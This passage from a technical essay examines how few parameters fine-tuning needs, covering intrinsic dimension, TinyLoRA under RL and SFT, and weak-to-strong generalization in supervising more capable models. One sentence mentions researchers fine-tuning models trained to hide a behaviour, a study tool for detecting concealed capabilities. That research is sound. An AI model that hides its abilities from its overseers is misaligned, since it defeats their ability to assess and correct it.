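Li and colleagues chose the 90% threshold because a 100% threshold gave unstable results. Matching a well-tuned model could take nearly all $D$ dimensions, but if restricting training to a subspace helped even slightly, the number needed could fall sharply. However, a model can reach 90% of the final score with much less than 90% of the improvement over its starting score.

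RoBERTa-Base on MRPC is a good example. With its internal layers frozen, it scored 68.38%, which is also the score for always answering that the sentences match. Full fine-tuning brought it to 89.31%. The 90% threshold is then $0.9 \times 89.31 = 80.38$, and a model that just reaches it has recovered

$$\frac{80.38 - 68.38}{89.31 - 68.38} \approx 57\%$$

of the gap. Recovering 90% of the gap would take a score of 87.22%. The RoBERTa-Large figure of 207 is for a different model, but the same problem applies to it.

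On other tasks, reaching the 90% threshold may require almost no change to the pretrained model. On SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, BERT-Base scored 91.95% after full fine-tuning and 88.81% with its internal layers frozen. The threshold is 90% of the full fine-tuning score, or 82.76%, so the model passes with those layers unchanged. An experiment that counted only changes to those layers would give an intrinsic dimension of zero.

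### Subspaces taken from a training run

Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023) report these scores in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*. They asked how much better a well-chosen subspace does than a random one. They first fine-tuned all of a model's weights and saved a copy after each pass through the data, usually 32 copies. For each layer, they stacked the saved weights into a matrix and used singular value decomposition to find the directions the copies span. They replaced the random columns of $P$ with those directions, then started again from the pretrained model and trained 32 numbers per layer (64 for the largest dataset).

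| Average over eight tasks | BERT-Base | RoBERTa-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Internal layers frozen | 69.81 | 57.04 |
| Random subspace | 72.54 | 71.13 |
| Subspace from the training run | 81.21 | 84.40 |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.13 | 85.43 |

With the frozen model as the baseline, the subspace from the training run recovered 93% of the gap for BERT and 96% for RoBERTa. A random subspace of the same size recovered 22% for BERT and 50% for RoBERTa. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021), an earlier study of image classifiers, also found that subspaces taken from training runs needed about a tenth as many dimensions as random ones.

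Zhang and colleagues' result does not show that fine-tuning needs only 32 numbers per layer, because they also left the token vectors and the classification head fully trainable, which adds more than 20 million parameters in BERT. The subspace also comes from a run that had already solved the task. Its directions contain what that run learned, so the 32 numbers only have to specify the solution's position along them.

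For a fairer test, Zhang and colleagues built a shared eight-dimensional subspace from one fine-tuned copy for each of the eight tasks, then left out the copy for the task they were testing. The remaining seven dimensions recovered about 50% of the difference between a random eight-dimensional subspace and full fine-tuning for BERT, and about 61% for RoBERTa. So different tasks use some of the same directions in weight space.

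Even this isn't due to pretraining alone. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT scored 75.23% in the subspace from the seven other tasks, but only 66.93% after full fine-tuning on RTE. One of the seven was MNLI, a far larger dataset for nearly the same task, so the subspace probably contained information from MNLI's labels. A subspace can therefore be small and transferable because of what the model learned from another task.

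### A few randomly chosen weights

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., NeurIPS 2025) uses a simpler restriction, training only a random selection of individual weights. In the notation above, each column of $P$ contains a single 1 and is otherwise zero.

Training only individual weights can require more trainable parameters than training along random directions. In the problem with ten sums, ten random directions were enough because each one changed weights in every group. Ten randomly chosen weights would work only if each group contained one of them, which happens about once in 2,600 tries. On average, it takes about 29 randomly chosen weights to cover all ten groups. Methods such as TinyLoRA avoid this problem by using the structure of the weight matrices to define their few trainable parameters.

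Even so, 10 to 100 weights could recover up to half of the gap. Recovering 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. The gap is measured from the pretrained model's score, so recovering 95% of it is a stricter standard than reaching 90% of the final score. These counts are upper bounds on the minimum, since a better choice of weights or a better optimizer might achieve the same recovery with fewer.

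A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, fits the relation between the number of trained weights $n$ and the gap recovered. On a logarithmic axis, which suits the range of these numbers, such a curve has the form

$$G(n) = \frac{1}{1 + (n_{50}/n)^s}$$

where $n_{50}$ is the number of weights that recovers half the gap and $s$ sets the steepness. For illustration, suppose that 100 weights recover 50% and 10,000 recover 95%. Then $s \approx 0.64$, and the curve gives 19% for 10 weights, 81% for 1,000 and 99% for 100,000. The first 100 weights bring as much as all the rest together.

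Donoway and colleagues report that the pattern holds across task formats, subject areas, model families and sizes, as well as for reasoning models and when models can use more computation to answer. They propose that each trained weight helps to encode how to reach knowledge the model already has. Some of the early gain may come simply from fixing the format of the answers. If a pretrained model loses points for answering in the wrong format, training a few weights may be enough to recover a large share of the score.

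The gradual curve is compatible with the sharp thresholds that Larsen and colleagues found. Each threshold applies to one performance target and rises as the target gets stricter, so many thresholds together can produce a smooth curve. A task therefore has no single intrinsic dimension. In these experiments, closing 95% of the gap took at least ten times as many free parameters as closing half of it, and could take hundreds of times as many.

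### Predicting the threshold

Finding a threshold normally takes many training runs. In August 2026, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, proposed calculating it from the shape of the loss. They approximate the loss near a solution as a bowl that is steep in some directions and flat in others. In the version of their formula that needs least information, which also follows from Larsen and colleagues' work, the required dimension is about

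$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i R^2}{\lambda_i R^2 + 2\varepsilon}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$, $R$ is the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra loss that the researcher will tolerate. A steep direction counts as almost one and a flat direction as almost zero.

If $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a hundred directions with a curvature of 10 contribute about 0.99 each, or 99 in total. A million directions with a curvature of 0.000001 contribute about 0.00001 each, or 10 in total. Training in a random slice should then need about 109 dimensions out of more than a million.

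This version tends to overestimate the number because it uses only the distance to the solution, not its direction. Distance along flat directions matters much less than distance along steep ones. In artificial examples with the same distance and curvatures, turning the path towards the steepest direction changed the threshold by a factor of up to 37. A refined formula that includes direction came within 1% of the measured threshold in six tests with curvatures from small trained networks.

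Those six tests measured the threshold for the bowl, not for actual training. For one small image network, the bowl gave a threshold of 431 from random starting weights, while training runs needed 3,072 or 6,144 dimensions, depending on the type of random projection. The optimizer contributes to the difference. On the same network, plain gradient descent with momentum needed 1.6 to 2 times as many dimensions as AdamW, the usual choice.

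Only one of the experiments used a pretrained language model, bert-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters. Cheng and colleagues kept its token vectors fixed and fine-tuned the other 413,314 parameters on SST-2 through a random projection. Half the runs reached the target by training 1,792 or 2,560 values, again depending on the projection. That is about 0.5% of the adjustable parameters, while two small image networks that started from random weights needed 14% to 32%. The image networks also differed from bert-tiny in architecture and task, and Cheng and colleagues rightly warn against extending the result to large language models.

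Their image experiments also show that an easy target can make the method look better than it is. A ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters reached its first target with about 6,000 free parameters. When the team trained the full network with better settings, its loss fell lower than the original experiment could reach at any dimension. In a later comparison, with both methods better tuned, a random subspace matched full training (90.33% accuracy against 89.95%), but it used 1,048,576 dimensions.

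### What a small number says about latent knowledge

A low count does not prove that the model already had the ability, because some tasks need few free parameters even without pretraining. In the original experiments of Li and colleagues, networks with no pretraining needed four free parameters to balance a pole on a moving cart, 700 to make a simulated humanoid walk, and 750 to recognize handwritten digits, all fewer than BERT-Base needed for MRPC.

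Cheng and colleagues' results support the same point about fractions. A small vision transformer, trained from random weights to sort photographs into ten classes, needed about 0.02% to 0.03% of its 1.8 million parameters, a much smaller share than pretrained bert-tiny needed. But the target was low, because the fully trained network that set it classified only 35.55% of photographs correctly. With a hundred classes, nearly the same network needed five to nine times as many dimensions.

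Aghajanyan and colleagues made a more informative comparison by keeping the task and architecture fixed and changing only the amount of pretraining. They pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks, including MRPC and QQP, every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily as pretraining went on, although pretraining didn't include those tasks. It was lower throughout for easier tasks, such as judging the tone of Yelp reviews, than for ANLI, a set of inference questions designed to be hard.

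The 90% threshold biases the comparison against this result. Each checkpoint's target was 90% of the score it reached when fully fine-tuned, and checkpoints with lower intrinsic dimensions tended to reach higher scores. For example, on a yes-or-no task where guessing gives 50%, an early checkpoint that reaches 60% has a threshold of 54%, which is 40% of its improvement over guessing. A later one that reaches 90% has a threshold of 81%, or 78% of its improvement. The later checkpoint has a harder target by either measure, yet it needs fewer free parameters to reach it.

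Pretraining must therefore supply something that these tasks use. It might supply a finished ability, or only useful parts, such as a representation of sentence meaning from which fine-tuning can quickly build a paraphrase detector. Larsen and colleagues' geometry allows for both, since it requires only that the low-loss region span a wider angle from the pretrained weights than from random ones. A third possibility is that pretraining makes a network easier to train on anything. Training on shuffled labels could test this. Without pretraining, a digit classifier needed 750 free parameters for the true labels and 190,000 to memorize 50,000 random ones. If pretraining lowered the count for true labels but left the count for random labels high, general ease of training could not explain the drop.

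The random labels also give a rough idea of how much information a free parameter stores in practice. A random label from ten digits carries about 3.3 bits, and the network used 3.8 free parameters per label, so each parameter stored less than one bit. If fine-tuning a language model is similarly inefficient, 207 free parameters can store at most about 200 bits. That is far too little to memorize the labels of 3,700 sentence pairs, so RoBERTa-Large must have relied on a rule that works across many pairs, and most of what it needed to apply that rule must have come from pretraining.

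Aghajanyan and colleagues give a theoretical version of this argument. For a model trained in a $d$-dimensional subspace on $m$ examples, the error on new examples exceeds the error on the training examples by at most a quantity of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, which does not depend on the total number of weights. The bound does not apply to ordinary fine-tuning, which can move the weights outside the subspace.

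By the same estimate, fine-tuning could add more new information when it trains thousands of weights. In the earlier example of a task that fine-tuning can only teach, the random three-digit codes for 200 countries contain about 2,000 bits. At one bit or less per trained weight, storing them would take at least 2,000 weights, which is within the range that Donoway and colleagues needed to recover 95% of the gap. So a model that recovers half the gap with 50 weights probably already had most of what it needed for that half, but the thousands of weights needed to reach 95% could hold a modest amount of new information. Donoway and colleagues describe the relation between trained weights and performance only as a potential way to separate elicitation from teaching.

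In Li and colleagues' digit classifiers, which were trained from scratch, a 24-fold increase in total parameters changed the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33. Size alone did not lower it, at least in these small networks. The decline in larger language models is therefore more likely to come from what they learn in pretraining, as the checkpoint results also suggest.

Newer models show a similar dependence on scale when the training data is small. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting held-out solutions. A low-rank adapter with 0.03% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning also brought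 large gains in the 32-billion-parameter model. The adapter still has about 10 million parameters, so its small share of the model is a poor guide to how much new information it could hold.

Researchers have also tried fine-tuning with few parameters on models they had trained to hide a behaviour, because the comparisons above all start from models whose abilities they didn't know in advance.

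## Low-rank updates, and why reinforcement learning needs smaller ones

The methods described so far treat a network's weights as one long list of numbers. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead modifies individual weight matrices. Each matrix turns one activation into another, so an adapter's effect on the activations is easy to trace. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) reports large gains on mathematics problems from using RL to train an extreme version of LoRA with 13 parameters. SFT did much worse at that size.

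### What a weight update reads and writes

LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W' = W + AB$$

This extends the earlier rank-one update to $r$ directions. The new update takes the dot product of the input with each of the $r$ rows of $B$, scales the matching column of $A$ by the result, and adds the scaled columns to the output.

The gradient suggests why a few directions might be enough. For one training example, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $gh^\top$, a rank-one matrix. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

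$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i g_i h_i^\top$$

Now suppose that every example calls for more or less of the same thing in the output, so that $g_i = -c_i a$ for a single direction $a$. The update becomes

$$\Delta W = \eta\, a \Big(\sum_i c_i h_i\Big)^{\top}$$

which has rank one however many examples there are.

The activations used earlier to illustrate the difference of means were (6, 1) and (8, 3) with the concept, and (2, 1) and (4, 3) without it. Let $c_i$ be ½ for the first two and −½ for the others. The sum is then (7, 2) − (3, 2) = (4, 0), which is exactly the difference of means. With $a = (0, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$,

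$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In this simple case, fine-tuning starts by reading the same direction that a researcher would find by subtracting averages.

In real training, examples require several corrections at once, and common optimizers rescale each entry of the gradient separately. LoRA also starts with $A$ at zero and $B$ random, so it initially projects inputs onto random directions. We therefore have to find out by experiment how many directions a task needs.

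*LoRA* (2021) introduced the method and tested it on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. With adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer, accuracy at turning questions into database queries was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 had about one direction in common, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. The paper warns that a small rank will not suit every task, for example one in a different language from the pretraining text.

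### When low rank is enough

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman, compares adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. In supervised training on instructions and worked reasoning, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters did too at first, but then learned more slowly after a point that depended on their rank. Schulman thinks they ran out of capacity.

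He concludes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when the adapters cover all layers, especially the feedforward networks, and have enough parameters to hold the information to be learned. Rank alone is a poor guide to performance, since adapters of rank 256 on the attention matrices did worse than adapters of rank 128 on the feedforward matrices, although each set had about 250 million parameters. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning at every rank.

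In reinforcement learning on mathematics, rank-1 adapters were enough to match full fine-tuning of the Llama-3.1-8B base model. But rank-1 adapters on every matrix of that model still have about 3 million parameters in total.

### Recombining the directions a matrix already has

Going much smaller requires fixing the directions in advance. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

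$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece takes the input's component along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The pieces are ordered from the largest $\sigma_i$ to the smallest, and the first few define the leading, or principal, directions of $W$.

Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, freeze the $r$ leading pairs of directions and train only a small $r \times r$ matrix $R$ between them:

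$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^\top = W + \sum_{i,j} \sigma_i R_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

Suppose $r = 2$, $\sigma_1 = 3$ and $R_{12} = 0.1$. The matrix $W$ writes the input's component along $v_2$ to the direction $u_2$. The entry $R_{12}$ also writes 0.3 times that component along $u_1$. The adapter can reroute and rescale signals among the directions $W$ already handles strongly, but it cannot read from or write to any others. It has $r^2$ parameters per matrix, regardless of the model's width.

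Under SFT this worked well with large adapters and less well with small ones. Mistral-7B, trained on 100,000 worked problems, scored 68.0% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, with 920,000 trained parameters, 57.9% with 57,000, and 67.0% with full fine-tuning. The choice of directions mattered only moderately. On the paraphrase test MRPC, RoBERTa-Large with a rank-4 adapter scored 87.5% using the singular directions of $W$ and 85.8% using random ones. On the film-review test SST-2, both choices scored the same.

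Morris and colleagues' TinyLoRA goes further and replaces $R$ with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices $P_i$:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} t_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

Only the numbers $t_i$ are trainable, and many weight matrices can share them. If the whole network shares a single $t$, training sets only how far every matrix moves along one fixed random direction. TinyLoRA therefore trains in a random subspace of the weights, like those used to measure intrinsic dimension, but restricted to the leading singular directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 196 parameters are enough to give each adapted matrix its own. With 13 parameters, up to 16 matrices share each one, and the whole update fits in 26 bytes.

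### Thirteen parameters on mathematics

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on 7,500 problems from GSM8K. Their RL method, GRPO, sampled four answers to each problem and rewarded those with the correct final answer. It then compared each reward with the group's average, so a group whose answers were all right or all wrong gave no signal. SFT trained the model to reproduce the dataset's solutions. They tried seven learning rates for each update size and kept the best one.

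| Trained parameters | GSM8K after RL | GSM8K after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

SFT worked best with at least a million parameters. By the team's estimate, it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

A second experiment trained the model by RL on harder problems and tested it on six benchmarks. The last column shows how much of the gap between the untrained and the fully fine-tuned model was recovered.

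| Trained parameters | Average score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 49 | 49.6 | 62% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 392 | 54.4 | 95% |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| All (7.6 billion) | 55.2 | 100% |

The gains behind these averages vary widely between benchmarks. Nearly two-thirds of the gain from 13 parameters comes from AIME24 and AMC23, two competition benchmarks with only 30 and 40 problems. Without them, 13 parameters recover 53% of the gap and 196 recover 90%. On Minerva Math, the figures are 11% and 88%.

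The baselines are a more serious problem. The model's GSM8K score before fine-tuning is 76% in the first experiment but 88.2% in the second, where training 13 parameters raises it by 3.6 points instead of 15. The 76% also equals the score the paper lists for a 3-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning, which may be a coincidence. If the 7-billion-parameter model can score 88.2% without fine-tuning, a different prompt or scoring rule could have produced about four-fifths of the 15-point gain, and SFT's 83% is not an improvement.

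Morris and colleagues also took the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores in the second experiment from an earlier study, SimpleRL-Zoo, which applied RL to base models. Their small adapters started from the instruction-tuned version. If the borrowed scores describe the base model, some of the 66% comes from the earlier instruction tuning rather than from training the 13 parameters. The 66% and 87% figures are therefore best read as upper estimates. RL's 8-point lead over SFT at 13 parameters is more reliable, because both runs come from the same experiment.

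### Relevant and irrelevant bits

Morris and colleagues attribute RL's lead over SFT to what each kind of training gives the model to learn. A worked solution contains the reasoning that matters, but also its author's wording, layout and choice of steps. SFT penalizes the model for every token it fails to predict, whether or not the token is useful. In RL the model writes its own answers, and the only outside information is the reward. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, but that bit is about what the trainer wants. Over many answers, features that correlate with success accumulate and the others cancel out.

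As a rough estimate, three passes over 7,500 problems with four answers each give 90,000 rewards, which carry at most 90,000 bits. If a written solution has 150 tokens and each token carries about one bit, the typical figure that Thinking Machines gives, the 7,500 solutions contain about 1.1 million bits. Thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold only 208 bits, so the adapter cannot store the data in either case, and what matters is which information training puts into it. Suppose a single trained number can make the model either check its arithmetic or imitate the dataset's phrasing. If 140 of the 150 tokens depend mainly on phrasing, SFT may well use the number to imitate the phrasing.

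Schulman does a similar calculation for larger adapters. Training on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supplies at most 320,000 bits of information, about a tenth of the number of parameters in a rank-one adapter for Llama-3.1-8B. The true amount is often lower. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, each reward carries at most 0.08 bits, and if it never succeeds, the rewards carry no information. This limits how much RL can add to what the model already knows, but 320,000 bits would still be more than enough for the 2,000 bits of random country codes in the earlier example.

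An experiment without gradients gives the best support for the idea that a few bits are enough. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) kept TinyLoRA but replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimization, which tries a setting of the few numbers, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses the results so far to choose the next setting. With up to four trained numbers, it matched or beat GRPO's gains. When the search scored the model on its most probable answers, it passed GRPO's final accuracy on that measure after about 2,000 answers, averaged over models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while GRPO used 101,000. Two thousand right-or-wrong results contain at most 2,000 bits, so the search must be choosing among behaviours that the model can already produce with a small update.

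Another experiment shows that small updates can work without a sparse signal. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a teacher by RL with an ordinary LoRA. They then trained a TinyLoRA student on the student's own answers, with the teacher giving feedback on every token, which carries far more bits than a reward. On mathematics, the student earned rewards about 10% higher than a TinyLoRA of the same size trained directly by RL for the same number of steps.

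This fits Morris and colleagues' explanation about relevance. Teacher and student start from the same model, Qwen3.5-4B, so the teacher's feedback mostly reflects what RL changed. But it also points to a confound in the original comparison, because RL used the model's own answers and SFT used someone else's. The methods therefore differed in the source of the text as well as in the reward. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on the model's own outputs. Training a 13-parameter adapter by SFT on the model's own correct answers would separate the two factors.

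Zhu, Alur and Kang built the small student to obtain a guarantee about new problems. Leaving out smaller terms, their bound has the form

$$\text{accuracy on new problems} \;\ge\; \text{training accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2}{2m}}$$

where $C$ is the size of the compressed update in bits and $m$ is the number of training problems. With their 456,285 mathematics problems, an update of 5,000 bits would cost about 6 percentage points. An update of 3 million bits would cost more than 100, and the guarantee would be empty. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's and within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy. The gains are therefore not memorized answers. Like a low parameter count, though, such a guarantee does not reveal whether the base model already had the ability.

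### Pretraining, Llama and instruction tuning

The number of parameters that RL needs also depends on the model. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models needed about a tenth as many as Llama-3 models for the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters but reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. Among 3-billion-parameter models with 100 trained parameters, Qwen averaged 74% and Llama scored 60%.

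One possible reason, which Morris and colleagues mention, is that Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Schulman ran his main RL experiments on Llama because Qwen's developers report pretraining on data that improves its mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what RL adds. If Qwen had seen similar problems, RL could still be eliciting a latent ability, but that ability might be familiarity with a type of problem, or even with particular answers, rather than a general skill at reasoning. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

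Instruction tuning may also explain the result, since it may already have taught the model to work through problems step by step, leaving RL little to do. The same paper also reports results for Qwen2.5-7B-Math, which has extra mathematical training but not the main model's general instruction tuning. If exposure to mathematics were all that mattered, this model should have needed the fewest parameters. Instead, 196 parameters recovered only 29% of its gap, and 392 recovered 70%. These figures may be more reliable, because the borrowed baseline is more likely to describe the right model here.

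Instruction tuning doesn't seem to be essential, however. Kulkarni and colleagues included the base version of Qwen2.5-7B in their runs, and they report that TinyLoRA keeps most of the gain of full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 models. For Llama, the base-model evidence is Schulman's rank-one result. Because it used millions of parameters, it supports the claim that RL needs only low rank, but not the claim that RL needs only a handful of parameters.

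Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, perhaps towards longer answers. Their results within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family give this some support, since larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their fully fine-tuned performance.

### Which directions the updates use

It is tempting to conclude that fine-tuning only recombines the strongest directions of the pretrained weights. Two studies of singular directions count against that.

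*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular directions of weight matrices before and after supervised training. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions had a low cosine similarity with every pretrained singular direction. The team calls these intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them among the ten strongest directions, even when it did as well on the task as LoRA.

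The team tested what the intruder dimensions do by weakening the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, cutting these directions to 30% of their strength lowered test accuracy by only 0.1% but removed a third of the forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on pretraining text. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. So LoRA adds new directions, but performance on the new task seems to depend little on their full strength.

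An intruder may also be a combination of directions the pretrained model already has. A direction that mixes 100 pretrained singular directions equally has a cosine of only 0.1 with each of them, so it counts as an intruder even though it lies entirely in their span. TinyLoRA with $r = 2$ can turn the two leading directions only within their own plane, where any direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with one of the original two. It cannot create intruders below that threshold, so any gains it makes in RL don't depend on them.

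The second study, *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), examines RL directly by comparing published models before and after training. SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the stored weights unchanged, and RL left between 36% and 92%. Much of this is a rounding effect, because 16-bit storage loses very small changes, and most of the difference disappeared when the team raised the learning rate. More revealingly, RL changed the weights that contribute most to the leading singular directions less often than chance would predict, and it barely rotated those directions, whereas SFT rotated them much more.

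The team also tested this by restricting RL to chosen weights. Training only the half of the weights most closely tied to the leading directions gave the worst results. Training the remaining weights together with the smallest ones, about 70% of the total, closely followed unrestricted RL. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the leading singular directions, was not clearly better than ordinary LoRA in RL and often collapsed at high learning rates.

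TinyLoRA seems to contradict this, since it confines RL to the leading directions, which RL otherwise avoids. But training may still reach a solution along those directions when no others are available. TinyLoRA may stay stable because its few shared parameters allow much less movement than the millions in PiSSA. Nobody has shown that the leading directions are the best place for a 13-parameter update, and *The Path Not Taken* gives some reason to try weaker ones.

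Avoiding the leading directions is also compatible with elicitation. A large singular value means that a matrix amplifies a direction strongly, not that the direction represents a useful concept. For example, a matrix might multiply its first input by 10 and its second, which carries a latent ability, by 0.1. Raising 0.1 to 0.6 makes the matrix respond six times as strongly to the second input, yet the change is small next to the 10 and leaves the leading direction untouched. *LoRA* reported something similar in GPT-3, where the updates amplified directions that the pretrained weights contained but did not emphasize.

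## Weak supervision and the proof that a known subspace speeds elicitation

If fine-tuning mostly brings out an ability that a model already has, the training labels may not need to be very good, because they only have to indicate which ability to use. Researchers have tested this by training large models on error-prone labels from much smaller ones, and the large models often outperform the smaller ones. A theoretical result from 2026 offers a partial explanation. If pretraining has narrowed a concept down to a subspace, training on a weak model's output can find the concept's direction within that subspace from few examples.

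### Strong students of weak teachers

The experiment comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The team, at OpenAI, wanted to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. For each task, the procedure was as follows:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model, the teacher, on correct labels, and use it to label new examples.
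2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gives the ceiling.

Weak-to-strong generalization means that the student ends up better than its teacher. The baseline for the gap recovered is the teacher's score.

The experiments used closed base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were answering yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets, finding the best first move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred (reward modelling).

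| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Most successful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size | A chain of models of increasing size, each teaching the next |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training on the text of the conversations first |

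The confidence term rewards confident predictions by the student, even where they contradict the labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little or hurt performance when the teacher and student were close in size.

Students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a similar pattern occurs in a small convolutional network. With plenty of data, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training,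 but training for too long can then make the student worse.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to memorize them. This fits the idea that students more readily learn what they already represent well, since a small model's errors probably don't correspond to anything in a large model's activations. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be different, because a model pretrained on human writing could represent them well and so easily learn to imitate its supervisors.

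The student's knowledge was also unusually easy to elicit. The pretraining text probably contained questions like those in the language datasets, and for the largest models, five examples in the prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks. To test a case without this advantage, the team took models pretrained on photographs without labels and trained them on labels from AlexNet, an early image classifier. The students still did much better than AlexNet.

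### The salience hypothesis

Burns and colleagues suggest that weak supervision works best when the concept is salient inside the student, and that fine-tuning can make it more so. They measured salience by how well a linear probe could read the correct answers from the student's last layer. The results, averaged over some of the language datasets, were:

- 72% for a probe trained on correct labels, with the student left as it was after pretraining;
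- 78% for the same kind of probe after fine-tuning the student on the teacher's labels;
- 82% for fine-tuning the whole student on correct labels.

Training on partly wrong labels therefore made the right answers easier to read, and closed 60% of the gap between the first and last scores. Weak supervision alone could not achieve the 78%, because the final probe needs correct labels.

The result has at least two explanations. Fine-tuning may have amplified a representation that was already there, as the salience hypothesis holds. Or it may have built part of the representation from the teacher's labels, which are mostly right and so carry information about the task. Probing every layer of the student before fine-tuning would help decide between them. In other models, truth is easiest to read in the middle layers, so the correct answers may already have been linearly readable in the student's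 middle layers but not at its last. If so, fine-tuning only had to carry them forward.

Evidence from different stages of pretraining supports the same conclusion. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints from Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. Early checkpoints failed to beat their teachers, later ones succeeded, and the transition was fairly sharp. Success also correlated with the degree to which a checkpoint represented concepts as linear directions. This correlation is weaker evidence than the transition because most things about a model improve during pretraining.

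### What theories with fixed representations explain

In the simplest theories of weak-to-strong generalization, the student keeps its representation fixed and trains only a linear layer on top. *Discrepancies are Virtue* explains how such a student can average away its teacher's random errors.

Suppose the teacher's features span $d_w$ dimensions, the student's span $d_s$, and the two subspaces have $d_\cap$ dimensions in common. The teacher learns from a small set of noisy labels and then labels $N$ new examples for the student. If both models can represent the task well, most of their error comes from the noise, and

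$$\frac{\text{student's error}}{\text{teacher's error}} \approx \frac{d_\cap + \frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w - d_\cap)}{d_w}$$

In the shared dimensions, the student inherits the teacher's errors in full. In the other dimensions, the errors act as random noise in the student's training and average out as $N$ grows. For example, a teacher might recognize a car's make from the shape of the body and a student from the logo. The teacher's mistakes about shapes are then mostly unrelated to logos, so the student cannot easily learn them.

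In simulations, the teacher had 200 dimensions and the student 100. With 10 shared dimensions and 1,000 labels from the teacher, the formula gives $(10 + 0.1 \times 190)/200$, so the student has about 15% of the teacher's error. With 90 shared dimensions, it has about 50%. Given enough of the teacher's labels, the student with 10 shared dimensions could also beat a strong model trained directly on the small noisy set, while the student with 90 beat only the teacher. When the original labels had little noise, the student could fail to beat even the teacher. This was consistent with a test on real data, estimating people's ages from photographs, in which adding noise to the labels increased the share of the gap that the student recovered.

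Averaging cannot remove a systematic error that the student can also represent, such as a teacher labeling every long answer as good. This theory also assumes a fixed representation, which rules out any change in salience, so it cannot explain the rise from 72% to 78%.

### Theories in which the representation changes

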